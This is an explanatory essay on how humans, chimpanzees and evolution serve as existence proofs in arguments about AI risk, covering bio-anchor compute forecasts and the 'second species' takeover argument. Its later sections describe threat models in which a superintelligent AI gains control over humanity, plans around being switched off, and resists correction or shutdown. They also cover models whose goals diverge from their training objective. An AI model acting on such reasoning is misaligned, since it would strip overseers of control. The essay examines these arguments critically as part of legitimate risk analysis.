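# Humans, chimpanzees and evolution as existence proofs in arguments about AI risk

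## What an existence proof shows

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because at least one case of it exists. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often use such arguments because many of the systems that worry them do not yet exist to be studied. They point instead to things that have already happened, and three comparisons recur often.

One existence proof is the power humans have over chimpanzees. The two species descend from a common ancestor that lived about six or seven million years ago, and chimpanzees are stronger for their weight. Yet humans decide how much forest chimpanzees keep, which suggests that greater intelligence can bring great power.

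Evolution also serves as an existence proof about goals. Natural selection favoured creatures that spread their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and eat too much candy. A process that optimizes for one thing can apparently produce minds that want something else.

Human care for others is a more hopeful existence proof. People come to care about their families, about strangers and sometimes about animals, and much of that care develops through learning. If brains can learn to care, perhaps other learning systems can too.

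A short wiki page titled *Evolution*, which lists the uses of evolution in discussions of AI risk, includes the variant that general intelligence must be buildable because evolution produced it. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* mentions another variant, in which people often cite the quick rise of humans from apes as a precedent for a sudden jump in what AI can do. All of these arguments have the same logical form, which is easiest to see in arithmetic.

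### From one case to a possibility

The number 2 is both prime and even, so the claim that no prime number is even is false. In symbols, with F(x) for "x is prime and even", F(2) implies ∃x F(x), "there is an x such that F(x)", which contradicts ∀x ¬F(x), "no x is such that F(x)". The object shown to satisfy F, here the number 2, is called the witness.

The number 2 proves that an even prime exists, but it doesn't show that even primes are common. In fact, all of the infinitely many other primes are odd. A single example refutes the claim that something never happens, but it may still hardly ever happen. How far one case should change a probability is a separate problem.

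Mathematicians often use "existence proof" for an argument that produces no example. For instance, one can prove that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational by considering √2^√2. If it is rational, a and b can both be √2. If it is irrational, a can be √2^√2 and b can be √2, since (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^2 = 2. Such a pair therefore exists, but the argument does not establish which pair it is. A constructive proof supplies the object or a method for making it. The existence proofs in debates about AI fall between the two, because anyone can point to a human being, but nobody has a method for building a human mind other than reproduction.

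Outside mathematics, the corresponding principle is that whatever is actual is possible. Medieval logicians expressed it as *ab esse ad posse valet consequentia* (the inference from being to being possible is valid). Modern logicians derive it from the T axiom, which states that if p is necessary, then p is true. By the same axiom, if "not p" is necessary, then "not p" is true. So if p is true, "not p" cannot be necessary, which is what it means for p to be possible. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which fell, so we know that it could fall.

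The principle does not hold when "can" means "is allowed to", because people sometimes do things they are not allowed to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemology of modality, moral and legal norms do not obey the T axiom, since people can ignore their obligations.

### Kinds of possibility

Even without the norms, "possible" covers several different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten uses of "cannot", including the claims that nothing can travel faster than light and that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. The first is true because of a law of nature, and the second only because nobody has built a fast enough plane.

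The trip to New York is about 5,570 kilometres, and it will serve for the whole range.

A claim is logically possible when it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible when it is also consistent with the laws of nature. A coherent story is enough to show that something is logically possible. For example, the idea of someone travelling in a hundredth of a second a distance that takes light nearly two hundredths contains no contradiction, so the trip is logically possible, but it is not physically possible because the traveller would have to outrun light.

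Meteoroids show that physics permits speeds high enough to cover the distance from London to New York in under an hour. They hit the atmosphere at 11 kilometres a second or more, and at that speed a body would cover the distance in under nine minutes. This doesn't show that engineers can build a vehicle that travels fast enough with living passengers inside. The International Space Station is better evidence for that, because it carries its crew over the same distance in about twelve minutes, though it doesn't start in London or stop in New York. Neither example helps a traveller estimate how long the journey is likely to take by present methods. Concorde used to take about three and a half hours, and an ordinary airliner today takes about eight.

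Philosophers often define narrower kinds of possibility by adding conditions to broader ones. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature, and achievable by engineers if people could also bring it about with the materials, knowledge and money they have. "Likely under present methods" is a probability, not a kind of possibility, but anything likely under those methods must also be achievable. An example that shows something is possible in one sense therefore also shows that it is possible in every broader sense, but not in a narrower sense without further argument.

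Not everything that is physically possible is biologically possible, and what a lineage can become depends on where it starts. For example, Knuuttila and colleagues describe how a lineage cannot pass from one viable form to another through a lethal one, because the organisms in between would die. Synthetic biologists, who assemble new biological parts in the laboratory, argue that engineering is free of this restriction. If they are right, engineers and natural selection can produce some of the same things, but engineers may also build things that natural selection would never have produced, while some of its products may be beyond the engineers of a given period.

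"Could" can also express ignorance. A detective who thinks the butler could have done it means only that the evidence has not ruled him out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, which is relative to a body of knowledge, and contrast it with objective possibility, which concerns how the world itself could be. The less someone knows, the more is epistemically possible for them, and the philosopher John Norton, discussed by Knuuttila and colleagues, objects that such claims derive possibility from ignorance. Many claims about what AI "could" do are of this kind. An existence proof is firmer because the witness shows that the thing in question is objectively possible.

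### Terms from evolution and machine learning

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving descendants become more common. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how this happens in an animal species. A generation is born, its members take many billions of small learning steps between them over their lives, and then they die and what they learned is lost. Because some of them left more offspring than others, the next generation has a slightly different mix of traits. Only this last step is natural selection; the learning happens within each lifetime and does not change the genes.

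Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries, on average, a quarter of her aunt's. So a childless aunt whose help lets two extra nieces survive spreads her genes about as much as if she had raised one child.

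On the machine side, a neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts those parameters to lower the network's error on a chosen measure. Write θ for the parameters, L(θ) for the error and η for a small step size, and each update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The minus sign moves the parameters the other way. With a single parameter w and an error of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, the next step moves it to 1.08, and it goes on creeping towards 3, where the error is zero. Large models have billions of parameters or more, but the principle is the same.

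The training objective is the measure that training pushes a model to score well on. For a language model in its first stage of training, the objective is usually to predict the next piece of a text. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* uses the simpler example of a program that classifies pictures, where the makers pick one criterion, correct classification, and keep it constant throughout training.

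The evolution comparison matches natural selection to gradient descent, inclusive genetic fitness to the training objective, and a human being to the trained model. Some writers also compare speeds. They argue that a slow outer process (selection) produced a much faster inner one (human minds and their civilization), and that gradient descent will do the same inside an AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope sets out this version of the argument and disputes it.

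Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system ends up with and the goals its makers intended. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, define the wider alignment problem by behaviour, as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. A system can behave as people prefer without having the goals they intended, just as a clerk who works hard only because the manager is watching behaves like a conscientious clerk until the manager leaves. Writers who call humans "misaligned with evolution" stretch the word, since natural selection has no intentions. They mean that human goals differ from the outcome that selection favoured.

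The manager's exit is a small example of distribution shift, a change in conditions from those in which a mind was trained or evolved. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs undergoes a distribution shift when it is used at dusk. The human taste for sugar underwent one when sweets became easy to buy. When sweetness mostly meant ripe fruit, liking it helped people to survive and have children, but the same liking now causes a lot of tooth decay.

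### The four parts of the AI versions

An existence proof about AI has four parts. The first is a witness, the real case used as evidence. The second is a feature that the witness has or is claimed to have. The third is a general claim that something is impossible, which the witness and its feature together refute. The fourth is a transfer, the further claim that what is true of the witness can also be true of AI. The three main comparisons have the following parts.

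| Comparison | Witness | Feature | Claim refuted | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other apes | Humans | Their intelligence gave them control over the fate of other apes | Greater intelligence never brings power over other beings | AI systems more intelligent than people could gain power over people |
| Evolution and human goals | Natural selection and the humans it produced | Selection for genetic fitness yielded minds with other aims | Optimizing for an outcome always yields minds that aim at it | Gradient descent could yield models whose aims differ from the training objective |
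| Human care | People who care about others | They acquired this care largely by learning | No learned mind can acquire good values | Training could give AI systems good values |

The first three columns form a complete and valid argument if the witness has the feature. The last column is a separate premise that does not follow from them, and most disagreement over these comparisons is about either that premise or how the feature is described.

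The witness in an existence proof can be ambiguous. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* gives the usual wording of the evolution comparison before attacking it: optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness did not make the resulting humans pursue that fitness in their own minds. One participant in the discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* observes that "humans" could mean individual people or humanity as a whole, and reads the original argument as being about individuals. On that reading, selection at every step promoted genes that built organisms good at making those genes more common, yet most people today are not single-mindedly trying to spread their genes. The question changes if the witness is humanity as a whole, because a species can multiply regardless of what its members have in mind.

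The claim of impossibility needs the same care. It has to rule out every exception, or one case will not refute it, and somebody has to hold it. An opponent who thinks that training could go wrong but rarely will is not claiming impossibility, so the evolution comparison does not refute their view as an existence proof, though it may still count as evidence of some other sort.

Writers can draw conclusions of different strengths about AI from the same example. One may conclude that no law of nature prevents an AI with some feature, another that engineers could build one, and a third that present training methods will probably produce one. An argument that supports the first conclusion may give no support to the third.

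### Explaining how something is possible

People can accept that something is possible and still be baffled by how it could be. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the philosopher William Dray described the kind of explanation that removes this bafflement. He was arguing against Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event means bringing it under a general law.

Dray took his example from a popular magazine. A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, describes a long fly ball that is about to hit high on the centre-field fence, then reports that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how anyone could have caught it. The spectators could have told them that the fielder ran up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

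Dray says the ladder explains how the catch could have happened, and that this kind of explanation, which he calls explaining how-possibly, rebuts a presumption that it could not have. The ladder does not show that the catch had to happen, which would be explaining why-necessarily, and knowing about it would not have let anyone predict the catch. A critic might therefore call this half an explanation. Dray replies that it completely answers the question "How could that have happened, in the light of so-and-so?", and that demanding sufficient conditions changes the question. He concedes that, once the how-possibly question is answered, it always makes sense to ask why.

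Later philosophers disagree about the status of how-possibly explanations. Those who explain phenomena by their mechanisms have mostly treated a how-possibly explanation as a preliminary version of a how-actually one, useful for guiding research until the evidence is available. Verreault-Julien distinguishes the two by whether they establish a possible explanation or the actual one. Persson, in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011), identifies three kinds of how-possibly explanation (epistemic, modal and ontic) and argues that each has a place in science.

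The distinction most relevant to existence proofs is between demonstrating that something is possible and explaining how it is possible, which Brainard draws in *How to Explain How-Possibly* (2020). The explanation has to relieve what Brainard calls an imaginative frustration, so that the person who receives it can picture how the thing might come about. Dray's radio listeners had the demonstration, because they trusted the announcer who reported the catch, but they couldn't picture how the fielder made it until they learned that he had climbed a ladder.

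It is hard to judge whether a result could occur elsewhere without knowing what produced it. Someone who knows only that a fielder caught the ball can't tell whether a fielder in another ballpark could do the same, but someone who knows the fielder used a ladder can look for one there. Similarly, anyone who wants to apply a conclusion about humans or natural selection to AI has to say what produced the relevant feature in the original case and whether AI has that too. If AI lacks it, something else might still produce the feature, just as a trampoline might have served the fielder as well as the ladder. Knuuttila and colleagues note that even when scientists know how a phenomenon actually arises, it can be sensible to ask whether something else could produce it.

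Possibility claims can also be useful when the possibility is unlikely. Epidemiologists build many models to describe what will probably happen, but they build some to explore unlikely scenarios that would be very dangerous. Climate scientists do the same, because governments want to prepare for more than one outcome.

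## Human intelligence as proof that general intelligence can be built

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across a wide range of tasks. Humans have it, so a physical process can produce it. The argument then infers that engineers could produce it too. This is the simplest of the existence proofs about AI because it concerns only ability, not the machine's goals or how much power it would gain.

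### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec was making the argument by the 1970s. He compared thinking machines to aircraft, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) begins with the natural history of intelligence, then estimates that computers were about a million times too weak to match a human. Moravec thought electronics could close that gap in ten years.

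*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, answers an earlier paper by Moravec and questions whether processing power was what computers lacked. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suggests that existing computers would probably be enough if someone programmed them well enough. Both men thought human-level machines were possible, but they disagreed about what was missing, and the existence of humans can't settle that.

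The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and the argument runs:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Defeaters include nuclear war and a decision not to build such systems, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers himself was a little bolder in his forecast. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

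Few scientists would deny the first premise. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to make the second more secure. Anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help, nonphysical processes or extraordinary luck would then have to reject the first. The case for the second premise is that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

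The second premise is the transfer, and it goes well beyond possibility. "Evolution did it" shows that the laws of physics permit general intelligence. "We can do it before long" is a claim about what engineers can achieve, and it depends on how hard the problem is. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, therefore break it into three steps:

- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolutionary processes.
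- If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They grant the last step. The middle step needs an independent reason for confidence in engineers, but they point out that enough confidence in engineers would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary. Most of their paper is about the first step.

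### Two universes

Everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, and this would be true even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two possible universes, each with ten trillion planets that have life. In the easy universe, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, which gives a trillion civilizations. In the hard universe, it evolves on one in a trillion, which gives about ten. All civilizations have the same population, and people think the two universes are equally likely before they consider their own existence. Which universe are they probably in?

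Someone who treats Earth as a randomly chosen planet with life will conclude that we live in the easy universe. The chance of finding intelligence on such a planet is 1/10 in the easy universe and 1/10¹² in the hard one, so the odds favor the easy universe by a hundred billion to one.

But people could not have found themselves on a planet without intelligence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, which here is everyone intelligent enough to ask the question. In both universes, 100% of those observers live where intelligence evolved. The observation is equally likely in either universe, so the odds stay at one to one, and human existence is not evidence of which universe this is.

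Under the *self-indication assumption*, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. The easy universe has a trillion civilizations and the hard one has ten, so the odds in favour of the easy universe return to a hundred billion to one. Someone who initially gave the easy universe a one-in-a-million chance would still end up favouring it by a hundred thousand to one.

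The size of the universes also matters. If each had only a thousand planets with life, the hard universe would almost certainly contain no intelligent life, so the fact that anyone exists would be strong evidence against it under either assumption.

Philosophers have not agreed on which assumption is right. The evolutionary argument still works under self-indication, but that assumption has a consequence that is hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom note that it requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Self-indication also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, there would be more civilizations, but fewer would arrive as late as ours, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed.

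The selection effect casts doubt only on the inference from the fact that intelligence evolved to the conclusion that evolving it wasn't hard. The existence proof still holds, since something that happens on one planet in a trillion is still possible. The selection effect also doesn't affect another of Chalmers's arguments, that the brain is a machine and engineers could eventually build a working simulation of it, because the brain can be studied however unlikely it was to evolve.

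### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Under the self-sampling assumption, only facts that observers weren't bound to find are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they won't necessarily find that octopuses did. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities, is therefore informative.

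Going from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal does not seem exceedingly hard, since several lineages have done it separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

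In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three readings of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily; the step from crow or octopus to human may be a hard one; or their wormlike common ancestor may have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. The last reading is a real worry because something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. Octopus intelligence might also be of a kind that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for everything else.

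Human-level intelligence evolved only once on Earth, which is weaker evidence than it seems that the last step was hard. The first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche, and humans have driven many other species extinct, so most civilizations would have no rivals even if the last step were easy.

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence, some of which weakens the argument. The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that there is no particular reason for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to match the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect humans to have appeared early, and they didn't. It is therefore probably much longer, which would mean that most planets with life never produce intelligent life.

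The same approach also suggests that evolution may have been lucky a few times on the way to humans, but probably not hundreds of times. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. If Earth has 5.5 billion habitable years and 1.1 billion are left, humans arrived after 4.4 billion, or 80% of the total. Intelligence would arrive that early on a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the planets where it evolves at all, which is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty and practically nothing for a hundred.

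This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the situation to picking a series of locks in an hour. Among the few people who open them all in time, a lock that would normally take a hundred hours opens about as quickly as one that would normally take ten. A step with odds of one in a trillion would therefore leave the same traces in the fossil record as a much easier one.

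Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Ege Erdil, in *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, mentions a stronger version, that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. That seems to go too far, because the last hard step might have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened in an ape. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption gives a mixed picture, with perhaps moderate support for the argument.

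### Turning the possibility into a forecast

If evolution was not especially lucky, engineers could in principle repeat it on a computer, and the computation evolution used would be an upper limit on what they need. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating a billion years of animal brains within one year would take a computer performing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of hardware progress at the usual rate wouldn't be enough unless engineers found much more efficient methods than evolution's.

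The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to predict when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that the method treats the brain as a "proof of concept", so whatever computation went into producing it should be enough to produce a general intelligence. It is hard to decide what to count as part of that computation.

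One of Cotra's six answers, the evolution anchor, counts everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons. These appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals have always been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as the average ancestor, with 10²¹ individuals alive at any moment and each performing about 10⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) a second. That makes 10²⁵ a second, and multiplying by the time gives

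10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. The other five anchors all required less computation and together got about 80%. The evolution anchor served mainly as an upper bound. Cotra put the chance that this much computation or less would be enough, with the methods of 2020, at about 90%. Engineers have advantages over nature because they can keep populations small and select directly for the abilities they want, while in the wild a clever animal may die of bad luck before it breeds. Training AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP, which the nematodes in the evolution estimate perform in a hundredth of a second.

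Most critics thought the ceiling was too low. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) found the general idea forceful and thought a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans, but rejected the details of the calculation. Cotra counted only the computation done by brains, but a rerun would also have to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a figure of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, though that much detail seems unnecessary.

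The selection effect also matters here. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a trillion, a single rerun will almost certainly fail, and a trillion reruns would take 10⁵³ FLOP. Erdil raised this problem and also found a way to reduce it. If success requires n hard steps, its probability grows as the nth power of the time, so with several steps, running one planet for longer works much better than running many planets. With six hard steps, a run a hundred times longer is about a trillion times likelier to succeed (100⁶ = 10¹²), so the compute needed rises only to about 10⁴³ FLOP. With a single hard step, running one planet for longer has no such advantage.

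Nobody has needed anything close to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run in its records, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure is about a hundred trillion times smaller than Cotra's figure for evolution. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would take another twenty years to reach 10⁴¹.

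Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the report was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation a task needs. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers and expected gains of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The evolution anchor contributed little to this error, and removing it along with the other outlying anchors would hardly have changed the forecast date.

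### What machines can already do

Once a machine has an ability, the machine itself proves that the ability can be built, so there is no need to infer this from humans. The selection effect also disappears, because people would have existed to see the machine fail.

By late 2026, AI systems can do a great deal of intellectual work, and people no longer need to point to the human brain to show that a machine could do it. METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to a day, and it got 49 right. In November, an OpenAI system proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about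 n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier described that month.

Humans are still needed as the existence proof for some other abilities. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and they estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

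## Human power over other apes as proof of what intelligence can do

Being good at physics does not by itself give an AI system power over physicists. Writers who think greater intelligence could give machines power over people usually point to what has happened to the other great apes.

Fewer than a million chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans live in the wild, compared with more than eight billion people. The human population grows by about 190,000 a day, so it gains more people in a week than there are wild great apes. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists all seven great ape species as endangered or critically endangered. Humans were mostly responsible for both the decline of western chimpanzees, which lost about 80% of their numbers between 1990 and 2014, and the growth of the mountain gorilla population. Mountain gorillas have increased from several hundred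 in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people guard them and send vets to treat them.

Humans have similar power over other animals. Wild mammals make up only about 5% of the world's mammals by weight, and people and their domestic animals make up the rest. Farming takes up close to half of all habitable land. Physical strength does not explain this power, since tigers and gorillas are much stronger than people, as Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

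### From professors to gorillas

Some versions of the argument claim much more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the comparison mainly to correct people's idea of intelligence. Quotessense reproduces a remark in which Yudkowsky advises people to think of humans as opposed to chimpanzees, not of a college professor. Professors have little more power than their neighbours, so picturing one leads people to underrate what intelligence can do. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Yudkowsky also used the comparison to answer the AI researcher François Chollet. This version claims only that a large difference in intelligence can make a large difference to what a species can do.

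The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the comparison to machines. In a 2015 radio interview quoted in Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), he said that machines more intelligent than humans "could be very powerful relative to us", just as the fate of gorillas depends on what people do. In another 2015 statement, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he made a stronger claim, arguing against the common assumption that people could switch off a dangerous AI. He asked why chimpanzees haven't switched off humanity, since humans also have an off switch, at the throat. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

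In the book *Human Compatible* (2019), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name *gorilla problem* to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. A longer extract in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* includes the premise that humans control other species because of their intelligence. Russell presents this as a problem to solve, so it does not rule out a good outcome.

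The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls it the *second species argument*, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo gives it four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
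4. They would therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that the AIs would have large-scale goals of their own.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more guarded, calling the short version of the argument suggestive but "far from airtight" before building a longer one. In a later essay, he reduces the short version to the conclusion "That's scary" and one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second species more powerful than humans.

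The argument is still in use. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), in Ukrainian, reports an October 2026 interview in which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark said that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool. Tegmark defines a species as something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, and AI can already copy itself. Tegmark then asks whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth and, if not, why they should agree to give that up.

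Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said the same month that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports an objection from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction is not grounded in science. The ape comparison can't settle that dispute because it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

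### The argument in steps

AI Impacts, a research group, breaks the second species argument into numbered steps. The table splits these steps into parts and compares each part with what has happened between humans and other animals.

| Step | Does the human case show it? |
|---|---|
| When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it | Yes |
| The reason is that humans are more cognitively capable | Only in part, since shared culture might explain it instead |
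| If a "species" with greater cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future | No, because one case shows only that such a thing can happen |
| The future will then lose most of its value | No, because this depends on what the new "species" does |
| AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability | No, because this depends on progress in AI |

The claim that humans will lose control doesn't follow from the two steps before it, although AI Impacts introduces it with "therefore". Intelligence could explain why humans prevailed over gorillas even if more intelligent species don't always prevail over less intelligent ones.

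The claim that humans will lose control also combines three separate claims. They are that a more capable species can gain control over a less capable one (capacity), that it will want to, or at least will want something that leads it to take control (motive), and that the less capable species cannot stop it (prevention). *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) separates similar conditions before it quotes Russell on gorillas. It describes a disaster in which a system is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, pursues a goal that almost everyone opposes, and resists correction or shutdown.

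Humans are good evidence for the capacity claim because they gained control. They are weaker evidence for the other two claims, which are generalizations that one case can't prove.

### Elephants, moths and calculators

Greater intelligence doesn't usually bring control. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. For nearly all of the time that animals with brains have existed, the most intelligent species on Earth controlled very little.

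None of this refutes the capacity claim, which is only that a more capable species *can* gain control. But it makes the claim harder to apply to AI, because it raises the question of what was different about humans.

Only some abilities help a species gain power over others. A calculator is better at sums than any human, but that gives it no power over people. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose group of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, and a calculator has none of these. The argument would be circular if "capable" just meant "able to gain power", because more capable species could then gain power by definition. Brock similarly complains that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness, but they don't learn from it which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position, or how a machine would turn those abilities into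 power over people who oppose it.

Carlsmith's report avoids the circularity by naming tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Testing whether an AI outperforms the best humans at these tasks requires no comparison with apes. The argument then relies less on that comparison, which seems right, since gorillas don't compete with humans at these tasks.

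Human control over other animals also has limits. Malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, although people have been trying to get rid of the mosquitoes that carry it for more than a century. Rats do well in cities where people want them gone. Humans have the most control over large animals that breed slowly and need a lot of land. A female chimpanzee typically has one baby every five or six years, so chimpanzee populations recover slowly from hunting. Humans are also large and breed slowly, so the survival of mosquitoes gives little reason to think that humans would be hard for AI to control.

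The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the gap between humans and chimpanzees was special because, in understanding and technology, it was a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. People already have symbolic language and science, which chimpanzees lack, and would keep them if a smarter machine appeared.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reply in effect that human ability isn't an upper limit. Their main example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that machines can far exceed human skill, although a Go program has no power over the players it beats.

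A better reply to Vinding is that one group can take control from another even when the gap between them is smaller than the one between humans and chimpanzees. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army numbered in the tens of thousands. Both sides had language, cities and metalworking. There is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent, but they had horses, steel and the advantage of surprise. The conquest that followed also depended on smallpox, an Inca civil war and many local allies, so it can't be credited to superior ability alone. Still, it shows that people can lose control to opponents they are able to understand.

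### Wanting control

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept that machines may become very intelligent but deny that such machines would want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans are descended from often violent primates, for whom intelligence was a way to gain status and have offspring. In their view, intelligence is a means, like horns or claws, and doesn't supply a goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

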